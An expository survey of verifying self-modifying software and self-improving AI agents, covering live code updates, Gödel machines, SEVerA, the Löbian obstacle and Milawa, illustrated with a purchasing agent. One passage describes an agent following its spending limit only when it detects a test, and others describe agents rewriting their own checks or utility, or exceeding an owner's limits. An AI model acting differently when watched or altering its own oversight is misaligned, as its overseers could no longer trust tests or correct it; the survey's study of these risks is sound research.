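### Changing a program while it runs

The atomic switch raises a separate difficulty, which is determining whether part of a program can validly be replaced while the program runs. Researchers studied this long before language models because telephone exchanges and banks could not shut down for every new version of their software. Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, defined when such a replacement is valid and proved that validity is undecidable in general. They then gave sufficient conditions for programs in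 a procedural language, one in which programs consist of functions that call one another. A change that meets these conditions is valid, but a change that doesn't meet them may still be valid.

Gupta's test requires the program to reach, some time after an update, a state that the new version could have reached by itself. In *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, Hayden, Magill and colleagues object that this is both too strict and too loose. Their example is an update to a file server that limits the number of connections from one computer. An update that keeps existing connections open could fail the test, because a computer already over the limit might never close its extra connections, while an update that cuts off every user would pass. They prefer to have programmers specify what each update must preserve for the people using the server.

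Sufficient conditions usually restrict when a change may happen. A common rule is to wait until none of the functions that will change is running or waiting to resume. In *A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions* (2009), Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues tested this rule on three years of updates to two server programs, OpenSSH and vsftpd. They applied the updates at different moments during test runs, for a total of 9.8 million runs. Without any restriction, 1.48 million runs failed. Under the rule, about 495 failed, but the rule also blocked 38% of the moments at which an update would have worked. A looser rule, which lets old code finish if it will not use anything whose type has changed, blocked only 24% of those moments but allowed about 48,000 failures. When the researchers chose a few suitable moments by hand, no run failed.

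The failures that remained under the stricter rule included cases where an update moved a preparatory step to an earlier function. The purchasing agent could have a similar problem if its old instructions tell it to check the remaining budget before each purchase and the new ones tell it to check once, at the start of a session. Either version works on its own, but if the agent loads the new file mid-session, it has missed the check at the start and no longer checks before each purchase.

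Waiting for the next session avoids this problem, provided sessions end. Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues had to divide some long-running functions into shorter ones, because the stricter rule would otherwise have blocked every update. An agent that never closes its session would need similar breaks.

### Self-improvement and the limit

An agent that can edit itself might be expected to improve its checker until it can decide what the original could not. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows why this cannot work in general. Let A stand for all the outside answers available to the agent, such as those in a database it can query. The theory groups together every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to A can solve:

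C(A) = {D : D ≤ᴛ A}

Here D is a problem, and D ≤ᴛ A means that a program can answer every instance of D correctly if it can consult A. Lu proves that an agent that revises itself using only A can solve only problems in C(A), even if it rewrites its evaluator and the code that makes its revisions. This is because an ordinary program with access to A can simulate the whole process step by step, treating the agent's changing code as data, and so can solve whatever the agent solves.

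C(A) does not include the halting problem for programs that consult A, so the agent cannot turn itself into a perfect checker for such programs. New outside information E can let it solve more problems, but only those solvable from A and E together. A fixed set of training data cannot add any, since a programmer could write the data into the program. The agent could still store more answers and respond faster every day without leaving C(A), and it could get much better at checking the edits that come up in practice.

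Lu's other results concern when a checker can stop testing. Suppose a hidden rule selects some of the last three binary digits of a number and returns 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. Tests on the inputs 3, 5 and 6 return 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both a rule that selects the two lowest digits and a rule that selects only the highest of the three, but those rules disagree on the input 1. The test on 6 was wasted, because its answer follows from the other two. Tests on 1, 2 and 4 would each have shown whether one digit is selected, and together they would have settled the rule for every number.

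Three tests can guarantee the answer for infinitely many inputs here only because the tester already has a correct description of the possible rules. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract such a description from arbitrary code. Even for two programs that always answer yes or no, no procedure can always produce a finite list of inputs that is certain to expose any difference between them. One program might always answer no, while the other answers no only until some long computation finishes. A checker that knows the two programs differ can search until it finds an input that separates them, but if they might be equivalent, the search may never end. A checker comparing an agent's old and new code has the same problem unless the form of the edits is restricted.

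Stable results do not prove that an edit has been checked enough. Lu shows that no general procedure can tell when a changing answer has settled for good, even if the answer changes at most once. In one set of simulations, 90% of inputs came from a narrow part of the possible range. A stopping rule that ended learning once predictions had stayed the same over two successive comparisons accepted a solver with more than the permitted 2% error in 193 of 600 trials. A learner that knew which inputs to test found the exact rule every time, with an average of 12 tests. These were small artificial problems with a teacher that never made mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about deployed agents, but they suggest that knowing how an edit can affect behaviour may be more useful than running more tests.

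### From the copy to the live agent

Even a correct verdict on an isolated copy may not hold for the live agent. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which a client obtains a token from an authentication component and uses it to call a server, which sends the token back to that component for verification. An update to the component introduces stronger encryption. If the update happens after the client obtains a token but before the server has it verified, the new version cannot verify the old version's token, although each version works correctly on its own. The paper proposes a monitor that follows these exchanges and permits the switch only when no token is awaiting verification.

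The purchasing agent has equivalents of the token, such as a question the owner hasn't answered yet. It may have asked her about a $120 chair and still be waiting for her reply when the new limit takes effect. Under the new limit it no longer needs permission, so it buys the chair, and then she answers no. Testing the edit on a copy that starts with no open questions would not reveal this problem.

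The live agent will also meet people and other agents that were absent from the test. Franco and Gershenson prove that individually safe agents can behave unsafely together. For example, two purchasing agents that must ask their owner before spending more than $50 could each buy half of an $80 order without asking.

Isolation can also remove something an edit relies on. When Yin and colleagues ran the Gödel Agent without restrictions, its accuracy on MGSM reached 90.6%, mainly because it had begun calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. With the network disconnected, those calls would have failed, and the test would not have measured how the agent performs with network access.

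Finally, the agent may behave differently because it is being tested. An ordinary program can check whether a payment address is real and follow the $50 limit only if the address is fake. A language model might respond to similar cues, such as suppliers that answer instantly or payments that never appear on a statement, even if no line in its file tells it to. Connecting the copy to real suppliers would remove some of these cues, but then a faulty edit could make it order real chairs.

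## Requiring a proof that an edit is an improvement

If a checker may refuse any edit it cannot decide about, it can require a proof that each edit is an improvement. Testing an edit on a copy shows only what the copy did in the situations tested, whereas a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite almost everything in its own memory, but only after proving that making the change now is worth more than carrying on as it is.

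### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine runs in discrete steps until the end of its lifetime, T. Its memory, a string of bits called s, holds a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software, p. At the first step, p has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can use any existing method, however poor. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to p.

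If the company had built its purchasing agent this way, the problem solver would place orders while the proof searcher tried to show that some change to the code was worthwhile. The criterion is a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step and E is the expected value. The searcher derives proofs from axioms included in the initial software.

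| Axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11 |
| Environment | Inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Uncertainty and text | The usual rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of memory were 010 at step 1 |
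| Utility | The machine's goal is the expected sum of future rewards |

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems. No sequence of these instructions produces an invalid proof, so checking a proof is easy and the difficulty is in finding one.

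A technique can also write a candidate edit into an area of memory called switchprog. This is a program that will rewrite p if it ever runs. It stays inactive until the searcher proves the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The proof must show that the utility of running switchprog, the program that makes the edit, at time t₁ exceeds the utility of letting the present software continue. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once such a proof is found, a routine called check confirms that t₁ has not passed, changes a bit called the switchbit from its normal value of 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can activate the edit.

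### Axioms about the software that contains them

The initial-state axioms describe the software, and the software contains the axioms. It might therefore seem to need a complete copy of itself inside itself, with another copy inside that one. Schmidhuber avoids the regress by having the software generate these axioms on request, and points out that a program can print its own text. This line of Python does so:

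```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap, %r, where the template itself belongs. The final command fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which is the line above. The program uses one stored description twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap. A Gödel machine can reconstruct its initial software by the same method and state any part of it as an axiom, which quotes the bits without running them.

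The machine also needs facts about its current memory. One instruction reads a region of memory and adds its contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. But reading memory can change it, much as Smith's debugger can disturb the program it examines. For example, the pointer to the current instruction changes many times during the reading. So the instruction first checks whether the region would change while being read, and if it would, adds nothing to the proof.

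### Why waiting would not have been better

Suppose the searcher proves the target theorem for edit A today, but would have found a better edit, B, next week. The right side of the theorem already includes the benefit of B, because letting the present software continue includes letting it find and install B. If waiting for B were worth more than installing A, the target theorem for A would be false, and the searcher could not prove it from true axioms. An edit therefore passes only if installing it now is better than whatever the present searcher would otherwise go on to do, a property Schmidhuber calls global optimality.

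He argues that the same reasoning covers every later edit, because the value of installing A includes the value of all the changes that A's software will make. A proof of that value may have to rely on the modified system's proofs being correct, and Löb's theorem limits how far a system can prove that they are.

An edit is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense if making it now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. A better edit may exist that the searcher would never find. Schmidhuber's theorem also only assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict one another, so they can still be false. If one axiom is that every supplier refunds faulty goods, the purchasing agent might prove that it should stop checking quality, and then lose money when a supplier refuses a refund.

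A wrong utility function can do as much damage even if every axiom is true. If the function counts orders completed without interrupting the owner and ignores their price, the agent may correctly prove that a $500 limit is optimal, even though the owner would have good reason to object.

### Which edits qualify

The switch program may rewrite all of memory except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input, so the Gödel machine has no protected layer around its checker. An edit might change only how the machine divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs, or add proved theorems to its axioms to save work later. The machine could also spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. It could even replace its utility function, if it can prove that the new one is better as judged by the current one.

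Small edits are often easier to justify than complete rewrites. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It may be able to prove that it should leave for the supermarket now without first working out the best route or tomorrow's plans.

The machine may also delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber's example is an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, so any further search wastes steps. This edit removes the procedure that approved it, so if an axiom later turned out to be false, the machine could no longer prove that a correction was worth making.

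### An edit that saves time later

Suppose the purchasing agent runs for 1,000,000 steps, earns one point per order and needs 100 steps of work to complete each order. It gives half its steps to the proof searcher, so it completes one order every 200 steps. At step 200,000 it has a candidate routine that needs 80 steps of work per order. Installing any edit takes 2,000 steps, during which the agent does nothing else.

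The agent could install the routine and keep the searcher, completing one order every 160 steps, or also delete the searcher and complete one every 80. The table compares each edit with leaving the software unchanged over the remaining 800,000 steps. The last column covers the case where running the searcher for another 100,000 steps would produce a second edit, which cuts the work to 50 steps per order and deletes the searcher.

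| Choice at step 200,000 | Orders if the searcher finds nothing more | Orders if it finds the second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | 4,000 | 14,460 |
| Install the routine, keep the searcher | 4,987 | 14,545 |
| Install the routine, delete the searcher | 9,975 | 9,975 |

If there is nothing more to find, both edits are better than waiting, and deleting the searcher is much better than keeping it. If the second edit is on its way, the target theorem is false for the edit that deletes the searcher, which would lose 4,485 orders. It is still true for the edit that keeps the searcher, which would gain 85 orders.

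That small margin depends on timing. Installing the routine delays the second edit by 2,000 steps, which loses the agent 40 orders, and the faster routine needs 32,000 steps to make them up. To prove that it should install the routine now, the agent has to prove something about what its searcher will find in that time. Schmidhuber notes that the proof only has to establish which utility is higher, without calculating either. This helps when an edit takes almost no time to install, but it helps less in a close case like this one.

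The target theorem also leaves out the time the agent has already spent searching for a proof, so it guards against a bad edit but not against a search that takes too long. An agent with no searcher would complete 10,000 orders in its lifetime. If the searcher finds nothing after the first routine, the agent completes 1,000 orders by step 200,000 and 9,975 after deleting the searcher, or 10,975 in total. If the proof had taken until step 600,000, the total would have been only 7,975. The edit would still have passed, because from that point the agent would complete 4,975 further orders with it and only 2,000 without it. With these numbers, the agent completes more orders than it would with no searcher only if the search finishes before step 330,000.

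### Missing proofs, slow searches and unknown suppliers

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any useful edit it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a real machine will also run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber argues that people can do little about unprovable edits either. But companies regularly install software because it did well in tests, even though nobody has proved it useful. A Gödel machine could use the same evidence only if its axioms let it derive a theorem about expected utility from test results.

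His reply to Rice's theorem is stronger. The theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, but a machine with a finite life meets only a limited number of events. That makes more questions decidable, though they may still take far too long to answer.

The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. If the language has 10 instructions, a technique of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of that time, so the search could take roughly 10²⁰ times as long as the technique itself would need. At a billion steps per second, 10²⁰ steps take more than 3,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, however large. The machine may later speed up its searcher, but the initial searcher has to find the first proof. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine useful theorems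 as extra axioms at the start, but leaves open which ones would help most.

The machine also needs a model of its environment. Schmidhuber allows very weak assumptions, such as that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. Weak assumptions are less likely to be false, but they rule out less, so they support fewer proofs. The purchasing agent would need axioms about how suppliers set prices and how the owner reacts to mistakes. If the agent contained a language model, the hardware axioms would determine every multiplication in the network, but it would be much harder to derive from them how often the agent will ask before buying a chair.

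In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a virtual machine they had built, a simulated computer that could run a first implementation written in self-referential code. They also described how different methods of proof search lead to different versions of the design. *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), a longer account, discusses the difficulties of writing a program that can reason about all of its own code. This work made the design more concrete, but neither publication reports a machine that proved a useful improvement to itself on a practical task.

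### The claimed equivalence with language-model self-improvement

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang presented a self-improving program and claimed that it is equivalent to the Gödel machine. The program simulates its own code for at most T steps, evaluates the record of that run and edits the code accordingly. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. By this theorem, for any computable procedure f that always finishes and turns one program text into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f produces from e's own text.

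The equivalence holds only after Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator and the editing procedure and add Schmidhuber's axioms and utility function. The new evaluator accepts an edit only if the record contains a valid proof of his target theorem, and the new editing procedure uses his proof searcher. Zhang and colleagues then argue that the two systems make the same edits in the same order and behave alike between edits. This is not surprising, since the new parts come from the Gödel machine and the two acceptance conditions are equal by definition, as noted in the proof. At most, the result shows that a self-simulating program can serve as the frame for a Gödel machine, and it does not make the proofs easier to find.

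The result also establishes nothing about actual language models. Zhang and colleagues state that their construction does not show that current models contain such a mechanism, and their review of experiments finds only partial self-knowledge. The guarantee of global optimality applies only to the version that requires proofs, where it holds for any T. Their discussion, however, concludes that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and approaches it only as T grows without limit. That conclusion fits the original program, which judges itself by a bounded trial run, but conflicts with the optimality theorem for the version that requires proofs.

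Another problem is that the definition of equivalence compares the edits and the behaviour between them, but not how long they take. A program that simulates itself will usually need several real steps for each simulated one, and a Gödel machine's utility can depend on every step. In the purchasing example, a delay of 2,000 steps caused the loss of 40 orders. A target theorem that is true for the simulated machine could therefore be false for the slower program that simulates it.

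### Proving that an edit keeps a constraint

A proof is much easier to obtain if it only has to show that the edited system follows a stated rule, because the prover doesn't have to predict future rewards or account for what the system might discover later. But such a proof doesn't show that the edit is useful.

*Certified Self-Modifying Code* (Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg, 2007) extends Hoare logic to machine code that modifies itself. In Hoare logic, a programmer states what must hold before a piece of code runs and proves what will hold afterwards. Earlier versions assumed that code in memory never changes. The paper treats code as ordinary data that a program may overwrite, and uses separation logic to reason about one region of memory without having to consider the rest. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg proved their method sound in the proof assistant Coq and applied it to examples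 such as boot loaders and programs that generate code while running.

If a program passes, every run from a permitted starting state will satisfy the stated conditions at the points where they apply, and will not get stuck on an instruction that the machine model leaves undefined. This depends on the processor behaving as the model describes. Passing does not show that the program finishes or that its changes to itself are improvements. A programmer could use the method to prove that a purchasing program that can rewrite the limit in its own code never sets it above 100. A person has to supply most of the proof, which must cover the changes in advance, so the method suits planned self-modification better than an agent that invents new ways to modify itself.

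Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, automate more of this work for agents that contain language models. A planning model writes candidate agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a condition Φ on inputs and a condition Ψ on outputs, and the verifier must prove that the agent f satisfies

for every input x: if Φ(x), then Ψ(x, f(x))

Verifying a large neural network directly is impractical, so SEVerA puts a guard around each call to a model. The guard tests the model's output against a local rule. If the output fails, the guard reports which conditions it broke and calls the model again, up to five times in the experiments. If every attempt fails, the guard runs a fallback, an ordinary program that the verifier has already proved will obey the rule. For the purchasing agent, the rule might be that any order above $50 needs the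 owner's approval, and the fallback could be to ask her. The verifier can then rely on the output obeying the rule without analyzing the model.

The guarantee therefore holds for any weights. Even if retraining made the purchasing agent's model propose the $120 chair every time, the guard would reject each proposal. If SEVerA has access to the models' weights, it fine-tunes the models after verification and does not need a new proof.

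Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with a version that evolves agents without formal constraints. The first two rows of the table are tests in which the agent succeeds if it adds annotations that make a program pass verification, without otherwise changing the program. The last two rows are simulated customer-service tasks with company policies.

| Test | Success without constraints | Violations without constraints | Success with SEVerA | Use of fallback |
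|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Retail service | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline service | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

SEVerA had no violations in any of these tests, as expected from the proof. The proof does not guarantee the higher success rates, which are an experimental result. The airline test set had only about 38 tasks, so the difference there is three tasks. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the gains to the constraints, which rule out shortcuts such as altering the program the agent is supposed to annotate. The gains on the annotation tests, 12.2 and 9.9 percentage points, are consistent with this.

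The proof depends on the user's axioms and on correct descriptions of the library functions the agent calls. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that Dafny correctly translates the verified program into Python, where it runs. The verifier rejects any program it cannot prove correct within a time limit. In a fourth set of tasks, recovering formulas from noisy data, SEVerA found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases.

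The guarantee also covers only what the rule states. It doesn't limit running time or the number of model calls, and an agent could satisfy the rule by using the fallback for every order, which would mean asking the owner about all of them. A large purchase split into small ones would pass a rule that checks each order separately. The customer-service tests avoided this kind of gap by checking each action against the record of earlier ones. The owner could do the same by writing a rule about total spending, but she would have to anticipate the problem.

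## Proving that the edited system will reason soundly

SEVerA can prove that an agent obeys a rule because the verifier stays the same while the agent changes. A proof is harder when the edit replaces the part of the system that does the reasoning. Suppose the purchasing agent is an ordinary program that places an order only after proving that the order is safe, and it proposes to replace its proof search with a faster one. Before activating this edit, the agent has to establish that the new search will reach correct conclusions about orders that nobody has considered yet.

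### Approving reasoning instead of actions

An agent that could list every order its successor will place and prove each one safe would have no use for the successor, because it would already have done the successor's work. Under what Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore reason about those actions abstractly, which they call Vingean reflection. Their paper is summarised in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems aligned with human interests.

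People already rely on this kind of reasoning. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and this gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would be good at it.

For the purchasing agent, the corresponding claim is "for every order b, if the successor places b, then b is safe", which covers all the successor's orders without naming any of them. Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not capture this kind of reasoning, so they study agents that use formal proofs instead. They doubt that real agents will act entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

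### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the main difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent can approve a successor built on the same principles as itself, which can approve another, as identical tiles cover a floor. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The difficulty arises as follows:

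1. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Activating a successor is an action, so T must prove that every order the successor places is safe.
3. The successor follows the same rule. By reading its code, the agent can prove that if the successor places order b, then □Safe(b).
4. To get from there to Safe(b), the agent also needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), or "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".

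The last statement seems harmless, since the agent already acts on T's proofs. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove a statement of this form only if it can already prove the conclusion:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

Suppose b is an order for 1,000 chairs that would bankrupt the company. To approve the successor by this route, T would have to prove "if T proves that the order for 1,000 chairs is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the order is safe. The same holds for every other order, so general approval would require T to prove every possible order safe, including the ruinous ones. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (Grigoryan, 2026) describes this as the agent having to prove for itself what it wanted to delegate.

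The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The method for constructing L in T is similar to the one that lets a program print its own text.

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can also prove that it proves line 1. Since anything that follows from provable statements is itself provable, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
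3. T proves □L → □□L, because there is a mechanical way to turn a proof of L into a proof that L is provable.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □L → □φ.
5. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. With line 4, T proves □L → φ.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can therefore also prove □L.
7. From □L and line 5, T proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the statement □φ → φ is equivalent to "T does not prove a contradiction". Löb's theorem then implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

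The successor may still be safe despite this obstacle, and the owner may have excellent reasons to believe everything that T proves. But the agent cannot approve the successor merely because the two reason in the same way. It could approve the successor if it had another way to show that the successor will never order 1,000 chairs, such as a spending limit in the payment system.

### A chain of weaker theories

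A theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way. Three generations of the purchasing agent could use these theories in turn.

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that acts on proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
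| Agent 1 | T₁ | T₀ |
| Agent 0 | T₀ | Neither T₀ nor anything stronger |

Agent 2 can prove that Agent 1 will place only orders that T₁ proves safe, and the axioms of T₂ then let Agent 2 conclude that those orders are safe. The same reasoning applies to Agent 1's decision to activate Agent 0, because Agent 1 needs a proof in T₁ for that action too. Agent 0 can still buy paper, but it can't use this reasoning to approve even an exact copy of itself.

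Starting with a stronger theory lets an agent approve more successors, but the chain still ends. An agent that begins with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of 100 successors. An agent could instead begin with a theory that has such axioms about every Tₙ, but its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, which would allow only n further edits. Adding infinitely many levels above that theory does not help either, because any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

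The agent also loses some ability to reason with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. For any given height of hydra, T₀ can prove that the player eventually wins, whatever the strategy. It cannot prove this for all heights at once, but T₁ can. Agent 0 therefore could not prove some general facts about long-running processes that Agent 1 could.

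In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had experts review three of MIRI's papers. One reviewer suggested adding enough of these axioms to reach any finite depth, or letting an agent improve some of its components as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it did not help with this problem. He accepted that finite chains help in a sense. But MIRI did not plan to run agents of this kind. It was studying the obstacle to learn what its models of reasoning lacked, so choosing a large number would have taught it little.

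### Trust that might run out

Parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol k, which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify, and the following axiom for every statement φ:

if k > 0, then □φ(k) → φ(k − 1)

Here □ means "provable in the new theory", which includes this axiom. Let φ(k) be "the successor's orders will be safe for the next k steps". If the successor proves φ(k), its predecessor may conclude that the orders will be safe for k − 1 steps, provided k > 0. The predecessor cannot derive the full statement □φ → φ, because it cannot rule out that k is 0.

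The theory is consistent because it has an interpretation for every value of k. If k is 0, the axiom requires nothing. If the theory holds when k is 4, then everything it proves is true for 4, which is what the axiom requires when k is 5. The same step leads from each value of k to the next.

People outside the system can therefore see that k may be as large as they like. But the agent has a guarantee that might already have run out, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to believe such a theory. The goal also has to make sense as "safe for k steps". An owner who wants to know that the agent will never bankrupt her gets a guarantee for only k steps, and the agent cannot specify what number k is.

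Another approach reverses the chain, so that each theory trusts the next one. In the simplest version, T₀ can prove that anything it proves is also provable in T₁, so it trusts itself and is therefore inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this step by attaching to each level n the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. Each theory can confirm the condition for any particular n. But if the condition held for every n, T₀ could again prove itself reliable, so T₀ proves that some n violates it, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. Almost no mathematician believes this. An agent that used T₀ could approve its successors forever, but would hold a false belief about mathematics if ZF is consistent.

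MIRI researchers implemented a form of reflection in HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that they had not tried it on a self-modifying program, and apparently had not built a checker inside HOL that could run on other proofs. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-on project was slow because HOL needed more development.

### Comparing a successor with its predecessor

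An agent can also approve a successor by proving that the successor is no worse than the agent itself, without proving that it is safe. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates this with a program X that is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can find out whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given statement, which no real computer can always do.

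All the rules below also require X to say yes to chocolate.

| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | X wins but can't improve |
| Y has the same source code as X | X wins but rejects even a harmless change to a comment |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X wins but does not accept itself |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | X accepts every program, including losers |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X wins and accepts itself |

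Under the third rule, X would accept itself only if PA proved that X is a winner. It would follow that PA never proves that a program which refuses chocolate is a winner. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible.

The fourth rule is less safe than it looks, because it makes X accept any program Y, even one that always refuses chocolate. Let φ be "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Suppose PA proves φ. Then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, Y is a winner if X is, so φ is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and X accepts Y.

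The last rule avoids this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X cannot lose in one step because it accepts chocolate. If everything PA proves is true, no successor X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. The same argument extends to any number of steps. X also accepts itself, because PA easily proves that X cannot lose in fewer steps than X.

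But this argument assumes that everything PA proves is true. We can assume this when reasoning about X, but X cannot prove it, so X can't prove that it is a winner, only that an edit doesn't make things worse. A comment on the post attributes a related rule to someone called Wei: accept Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and that the only programs Y accepts are ones X would also accept. Another programmer had already built a proof checker that uses a similar standard.

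### Milawa: replacing a proof checker

Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover that extends itself, for his doctoral dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). It starts with a simple proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only very small steps. Davis then built ten more, up to Level 11, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before. Milawa replaces its checker with a new one only after the current checker has accepted a proof of the following statement:

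for every φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then a Level 1 proof of φ exists

For example, Level 1 has no rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A". It does have the axiom "not A, or A", and a rule that turns "A or B" and "not A, or C" into "B or C". With A in place of C, this rule gives "B or A". A higher level can accept the swap as a single step. To justify it, Davis only had to show that the longer Level 1 version works for every A and B. Larger steps, such as a whole series of algebraic simplifications, need longer justifications of the same kind.

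Davis first used Level 11 to find the proofs for every level, without yet trusting it. Software then translated them so that Level 1 could check the proof for Level 2, Level 2 the proof for Level 3, and so on, which kept the proofs to a manageable size. Anyone who trusts Level 1 therefore has reason to trust Level 11.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the required statement has the form "if the new checker accepts φ, then □φ", which concerns only whether φ has a proof, not whether φ is true. When Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, Milawa treats φ as proved, but it does so by a rule built into the program that applies only after a checker has accepted a proof. The statement □φ → φ would let the theory reason from the mere assumption that a proof exists, and line 5 in the proof of Löb's theorem depends on this.

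Someone has to prove that Milawa's built-in rule is reliable, although Milawa's own logic does not have to. Davis made Level 1 simple enough for people to inspect. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), Davis and Magnus Myreen also used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to prove that Milawa's 2,000-line Lisp kernel never accepts a false statement, even when it runs as machine code on a verified version of Lisp. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so the trust again comes from a stronger theory, but Milawa needs this outside proof only once rather than for each new level.

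The same standard would let the purchasing agent install its faster proof search if it could prove that the new search approves only orders that the old system could, in principle, have proved safe. It would rule out several other kinds of edit:

- Adding an axiom that lets the agent prove something new, even if the axiom is true. Milawa's higher levels find proofs faster, but they have no theorems that Level 1 lacks.
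- Relying on experience. A statistical check that has been right about 10,000 suppliers still gives no Level 1 proof about the next one.
- Correcting an error in Level 1 by accepting a conclusion that it wrongly excludes. If Level 1 accepts something false, later levels can inherit that mistake too.

A checker that accepts nothing would meet Milawa's standard, because the required statement is then trivially true. The standard therefore prevents new errors but does not guarantee that the replacement is useful.

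*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar standard to a descendant of Smith's 3-Lisp. In this system, a program can change how the interpreter applies a function to its arguments, but only with a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that programs that already worked keep their results. Lean, another proof checker, checks the proof before the change takes effect. In Amin's example, the expression (2 3 4) originally has no meaning because 2 is not a function. An edit that makes it multiply the three numbers, giving 24, is acceptable because (+ 1 2) still returns 3. The system rejects an edit that doubles every numerical result, since (+ 1 2) would then return 6.

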